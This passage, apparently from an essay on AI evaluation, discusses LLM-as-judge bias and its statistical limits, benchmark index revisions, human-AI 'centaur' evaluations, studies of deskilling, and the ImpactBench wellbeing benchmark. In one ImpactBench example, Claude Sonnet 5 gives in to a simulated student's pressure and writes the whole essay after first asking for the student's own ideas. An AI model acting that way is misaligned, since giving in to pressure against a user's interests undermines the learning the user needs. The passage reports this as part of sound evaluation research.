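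The method also does not prove that models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. This fits the evidence that tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in much the same order.

The ratings still help explain conflicting results. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that studies disagree about whether AI can reason partly because their tests require very different amounts of reasoning. Microsoft says the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of questions, which saves money.

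### Can a model do the marking?

Someone has to judge the quality of travel guides, business plans and legal advice, and expert judges are expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that executives face, notes that the original experts may no longer be available when a new model comes out, and different experts would give different marks. The researchers would have to repeat the whole study to make a fair comparison.

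A language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes systematic mistakes. White and colleagues note that models tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that verdicts can depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt.

A judge can also penalise models for being more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge marks a true-or-false test of 100 questions using its own answers, 84 of which are correct. A model that makes the same 16 mistakes scores 100%. A model that gets those 84 right and six more scores 94%, because the judge marks the six extra correct answers wrong. A perfect model scores 84%.

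In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that the ranking is reversed in this way whenever the tested models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. With real models on MMLU the effect was less extreme, but using Llama 3's answers as the key still scrambled the order of the top ten. High agreement with experts is not enough to prevent this. If a judge agrees with them 85% of the time and nothing else is known about its mistakes, two models must differ by more than 30 points for their order to be certain.

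Researchers can correct a judge's bias by having people mark some of the same answers. If a person's mark is $s$ and the judge's is $\tilde{s}$, the corrected score is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

The first term is the judge's average score over a large number $N$ of answers, and the second is its average error on $n$ other answers that people have also marked. For example, if the judge passes 78% of 200 answers and people pass 72% of the same answers, its average error is 6 percentage points. If it passes 80% of 10,000 other answers, the corrected score is 74%.

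This removes the bias, but the correction is only as precise as the human sample allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, and the best possible weighting of human and judge marks, researchers still need a share $1-\rho^2$ of the human labels they would need without a judge. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is marking, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so a study that needed 1,000 human labels without a judge would still need at least 500.

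The reason is easiest to see when the judge and the model are equally good. If each gets 10% of a true-or-false test wrong, and never on the same questions, the judge rejects 20% of the model's answers, but half of those answers are correct. In this example $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so the study would still need about 560 human labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit, and exceeded one half only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. Model judges are therefore more useful for checking small, cheap models than for checking a new model that may be the best available.

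A judge might avoid this limit if it could recognise good answers that it couldn't produce. White and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and found signs that models struggle to check answers to problems they struggle to solve. They don't regard the result as definitive, and it may not hold for tasks where checking is much easier than solving.

### Changing what goes into an index

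Independent testers also have to decide when to drop an old test. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, has retired MMLU-Pro and leaves out the CritPt physics questions that leading models always solved. In October 2026 it also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond.

These changes make the best models easier to tell apart, but they can also change a model's index score when the model itself hasn't changed. For example, model A might lead model B by half a point on an index that averages ten tests. If the testers replace a test that A won by six points with one on which the two tie, A falls 0.6 points relative to B, and B takes the lead. To keep scores comparable, testers also have to run older models on the new tests, which adds to the cost of every revision.

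Dropping questions that the best models have solved can also hide weaknesses in other models. A new model might solve 28 of the 40 remaining CritPt questions but only 20 of the 30 that Artificial Analysis left out. It would score 70% on the remaining questions, just behind GPT-6 Astra's 72%. On all 70 questions, it would score 69%, while GPT-6 Astra would score about 84% if it still solved the 30 omitted questions. Running the omitted questions occasionally would reveal such weaknesses at little extra cost.

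A tester must also decide what the replacement should measure. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive but fairly well understood, while there is no comparably clear way to create meaningful tests of the best models.

### When the new test measures the wrong thing

LiveBench's reasoning questions are supposed to test only logical and spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that the questions also depend substantially on other abilities, so a model's failures could have little to do with its reasoning. Replacing the questions every month doesn't fix this if the new ones depend just as much on those other abilities.

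Demand ratings can reveal this kind of mismatch, but only for abilities that the questions require and the scales cover, so they can't show what a test has left out. In the Oxford trial, many people gave the chatbot only some of their symptoms, and it often failed to find out the rest. Even a medical exam with new questions every month and a flawless answer key would give the model all the relevant symptoms at the start.

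## How could people and AI be evaluated together?

A medical exam could test how well a chatbot questions a patient if someone played the patient. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose including people in tests for many kinds of work. In what they call a "centaur evaluation", a person and an AI system solve tasks together, and the examiner scores the joint result. The name comes from "centaur chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help. The former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced it after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024).

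Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a page about the project, lists three things the organisers must decide: who takes part and how much training they get, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result, including limits on time and computing. The organisers can also record the conversations to find out why a team failed. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots and METR's trials of coding tools had already tested people and AI together, but neither was set up to be repeated for each new model.

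### How is a joint score calculated?

Haupt and Brynjolfsson borrow the production function, which economists use to relate a company's output to its capital and labour:

$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

Here $Y$ is the team's score with AI system $i$, $K$ is the computing budget, and $L$ is the number of minutes the person may spend. Setting $K$ to zero gives the person's score without AI, and setting $L$ to zero gives the AI's score without a person. The organisers compare systems at the same $K$ and $L$, so no system can score higher by using more computing or more of the person's time.

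Suppose an accountant has 60 minutes to sort 100 expense claims into tax categories. She takes three minutes per claim and is always right. Two AI systems have the same computing budget, which is enough to answer all 100. System A gets 90 right but doesn't indicate which answers are doubtful. System B gets 85 right but marks 20 answers as uncertain, including 12 of its 15 mistakes.

The accountant has time to check 20 answers. With System A she has to pick them at random, so on average she finds two of the ten mistakes. With System B she checks the marked answers and finds 12 mistakes.

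| Correct answers out of 100 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant alone | 20 | 20 |
| AI alone | 90 | 85 |
| Accountant and AI | 92 | 97 |

System A would rank first on an ordinary leaderboard, but the accountant does better with System B. The joint ranking also depends on how much time she has. With 30 minutes, she would average 91 with either system, and with less time she would do better with System A. A leaderboard of joint scores would therefore have to include the time limit, and preferably show results for several.

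The function also shows how many correct answers an extra minute adds. During the first hour with System B, each minute adds 0.2. After that, each minute adds only about 0.01, because the last three mistakes are scattered among 80 unmarked answers. Her employer might reasonably tell her to stop after the first hour.

Something similar can happen with real systems. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make its team with people less effective, because people struggle to predict when a very complex model will be wrong.

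### Do tests of AI alone encourage replacing people?

Kulveit and colleagues object to what they call the "Replacement Paradigm", in which AI researchers usually consider a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. Developers then work to raise that kind of score and have little reason to improve skills that matter only when a person is involved, such as asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or teaching. Economists expect technology that complements workers to raise productivity and often wages, while technology that substitutes for them can push wages down. If tests steer developers towards substitutes, the choice of test affects who gains from AI. Haupt makes the same complaint on the project's page, writing that "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily".

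There is good evidence that benchmarks influence what researchers work on. The further claim that testing AI without people leads to products that replace people is plausible but untested. Even without benchmarks, companies would have reasons to build such products, since a client may pay more for a finished project than for help with one.

One figure that Kulveit and colleagues report points the other way. In the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Anthropic's models, the share of tasks classified as augmenting human work rose from 47% in 2025 to 52% more recently, although most benchmarks still tested AI alone. But the data cover only one company's users, and an automatic system classified the tasks. The share might also have risen faster with different benchmarks.

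Joint scores wouldn't always protect jobs either. In the invented example, an hour of the accountant's time adds only two correct answers to System A's work. An employer who saw that result might do without her.

A developer could test the claim more directly by training one version of a model to raise its score when working alone and another to raise its score when working with a partner. It could then give each version to one of two similar groups of workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the group using the second version should do better work and hand over whole tasks less often.

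### Tasks that need both partners

Organisers can open an existing benchmark to teams of people and AI or write new tasks for them. *CentaurEval*, first released as *HAI-Eval* (2025), uses 45 templates to generate new programming tasks, designed so that neither a person nor a language model can complete them alone. The person has to interpret a complicated situation and choose a strategy, and the model helps carry it out quickly.

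In Paper Notes' *CentaurEval*, models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. Help from AI thus raised people's success rate by almost two-thirds. These figures don't show that teams are better at programming in general, because the makers chose tasks that are nearly impossible for models alone. The gap could also shrink quickly as models improve.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first test based on ordinary work. It would compare four ways of fixing real problems from open-source projects: a programmer alone, AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. The researchers would record how many problems each team solved, how long it took, and whether reviewers accepted the code. They would also check how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. Participants would solve other problems without AI before and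 after the session, so the researchers could see whether they had learned anything.

The way people and AI divide the work can matter as much as the model. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Chan in which people did creative work with language models. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when the model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because they stayed too close to its ideas. A single joint score for each model would not show this difference.

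### Testing AI in a whole organisation

Angela Aristidou's *AI benchmarks are broken. Here's what we need instead*, which MIT Technology Review published in March 2026, proposes evaluating AI within teams and organisations over long periods. This could reveal problems that a test of one user would miss. Suppose an AI system drafts discharge letters and saves each of a hospital's 20 doctors 15 minutes a day, or five hours in total. If the hospital's pharmacists then spend six extra hours a day correcting the lists of medicines, the hospital loses an hour a day, even though a test of doctors using the system would count it as a success.

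A longer test could also show whether early results last. Kulveit and colleagues cite Schmutz and colleagues, who found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination and communication. Trust also tends to fall over time, because people overestimate the AI at first. But people may get better at using a tool with practice, so the results of a one-day trial could be either too high or too low.

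Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, make a related proposal. They want companies to test AI products with real users in their own workflows, both before and after release. (They run organisations that carry out evaluations, so they would benefit if companies agreed.)

A hospital's staff, rules and patients also change during a year-long study, which makes the AI's effect hard to isolate. The hospital could introduce the AI on half its wards, chosen at random, and use the other half as a comparison for six months before introducing it there too. A new model might still replace the tested one before the study ended. Such studies therefore suit questions that should still matter after the model is replaced, such as whether tired staff notice an AI's mistakes.

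### What happens to people's own skills?

A person and an AI can do excellent work together while the person gets worse at working alone. This matters if the AI fails, or if the person is supposed to catch its mistakes.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the drop.

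A longer Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
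|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement after they accounted for differences between doctors. Without that adjustment, the doctors appear to have kept more than half of the gain. This is misleading because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and those who did the most had found more polyps than average from the start. If each doctor had gone back to their original rate, the final figure would still have been about 36%.

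The experienced doctors' results don't rule out a loss of skill, because the trial's margin of error includes a fall in their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The two studies give some reason to check for lost skill, but they don't show that it usually happens.

The evidence of harm is stronger for learning a new skill, because it comes from a randomised trial. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the trial, for which Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers. They knew Python but not Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code). All of them built two features with Trio and then took a quiz, but only half could use AI for the coding.

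The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, according to Engineer's Codex. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the AI group would have ranked at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which programmers need to find faults in code written by AI. The AI group's median time was about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for the other group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

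The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a conclusion that many readers drew and that Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. The AI group was no slower, and the quiz measured what people had just learned about one library, so it can't show whether they lost skills they already had. Some participants also learned well with AI, typically by asking for explanations as well as code. However, they chose to work that way and may have been keener learners anyway.

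Two other studies suggest that how people practise matters, although neither establishes the cause. In one, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but they may have been weaker to begin with. Their scores while using AI also overstated how well they would do without it.

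*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice linked to AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. One explanation is that elite users added AI to their practice, while others let it replace practice. A user from each group could submit the same code and get the same joint score, even if their own skills differed.

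Testing people without AI, before and after they use it, would show whether their own abilities had changed. Ideally, researchers would repeat the test months later, since an immediate quiz can't show how much people will remember later.

### ImpactBench: testing how AI treats its users

Chatbots can affect more than people's skills. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave in ways that experts think support or harm people's wellbeing. They took 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, covering subjects from physical health to emotional dependence. Of these criteria, 460 describe helpful behaviour and 349 describe harmful behaviour.

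The researchers used a language model to write three scenarios per criterion, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user for up to six turns and tried to provoke a failure, for example by pressing for a direct answer. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether the behaviour had occurred. The researchers tested ten models on all the scenarios, which produced 48,540 conversations.

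The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They differed much more in how often they avoided the harmful behaviour, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Results were worst for learning and skills, where models showed the helpful behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided the harmful one 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay.

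These percentages don't show how often chatbots harm people. The simulated users were deliberately persistent, and no real person took part in the conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they measured behaviour that may affect people, not the effects themselves. Results from simulated users also call for caution because simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial did far better than real ones.

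The criteria also contain value judgements. ImpactBench treats completing a student's task without any teaching as harmful. That makes sense for an essay meant to teach the student, but a parent who wants a letter to the council may not want a lesson in writing one.

The judging was fairly reliable but not neutral. The judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of cases on the four criteria that several of them reviewed. But the experts often disagreed with each other, and they considered the example conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second on both measures. Language models tend to favour their own answers, so a judge from a company with no model in the test would have been a better choice.

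A next step would be to randomly assign real people to models with high and low ImpactBench scores, then test their skills and wellbeing after several months. That would show whether the scores predict how models affect people.

### Cost, variation and results that date

People are expensive to test, and they vary. Suppose participants' scores with the same AI system typically differ from the average by 15 points, and researchers want to detect a five-point difference between two systems. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

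$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the variation between people and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The two numbers in brackets set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of finding a real difference at 80%. With $\sigma = 15$ and $\delta = 5$, each group needs about 141 people. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in its first trial, an hour with each of them would cost about $42,000.

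Kulveit and colleagues recommend having each person use both systems, which removes much of the variation. If people who do well with one system also tend to do well with the other (a correlation of 0.7), 43 people would be enough, and two hours with each would cost about $13,000. The researchers would have to vary the order and use different tasks, because people learn from the first session. The study would still cost far more than running a multiple-choice test, but little compared with what companies spend developing a leading model.

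Variation also makes results hard to reproduce. A second team may recruit people who are better at using AI and get a different ranking. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure this skill first. They also suggest using simulated people for early tests, but only to choose which systems to test with real people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that no widely trusted simulator exists yet, but that organisers can already run centaur evaluations with paid online workers, in competitions, or inside products that people use.

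The results of even a well-run trial may come out when hardly anyone still uses the model it tested. Organisers could test a new model within days if they kept a group of participants and a set of tasks ready. For a while, they could also reuse scores from people who worked without AI. But METR found that some programmers now refuse to work without AI, which makes those scores harder to collect.

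### When the AI does better without a partner

People and AI can do better together than either does alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI appraised medical evidence together. They were 89% to 96% accurate on one part of the task, better than people or AI alone. But a person can also make the results worse by overruling a good AI system.

Suppose someone checks every answer an AI gives. They correct 60% of its mistakes, but they also change 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the person corrects 9 mistakes in every 100 answers and adds about 4, so the team does better than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 95%, the person corrects only 3 mistakes and adds almost 5, so the team does worse than the AI alone, even though the person checks just as carefully. Checking stops helping once the AI's accuracy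 reaches about 92%.

As models improve, more tasks may pass that point. Kasparov noted that the human player's role in centaur chess changed as the programs got stronger. A centaur evaluation can detect when a task has passed that point because it also scores the AI alone. If the team scores lower than its AI, that is a poor argument for keeping the person in the same role, though the person may still be useful in another, such as deciding which tasks to give the AI. Anyone who wants to keep a person in the same role for another reason, such as accountability, should say so and accept the lower score.

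It makes sense to test an AI alone when it will work alone. Passengers in a driverless car can't be expected to correct its steering, so the car has to be safe without them. Software that sorts millions of messages nobody will read also has to work without human help. When a computer can check the result, as with a formal mathematical proof, adding a human partner may only make the test more expensive.

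Kulveit and colleagues still recommend cheap tests of AI alone to screen new models, then simulated partners to improve the design, and real participants when a system is close to release. Researchers comparing two training methods can often stop after the first stage, because differences between people would make the comparison harder.

Evaluating dangerous abilities often requires testing both the AI alone and people using it. Tests of the AI alone can show whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack without supervision. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that such tests would greatly underestimate the risk of the same model helping a person who already has a laboratory and some training to make a weapon.
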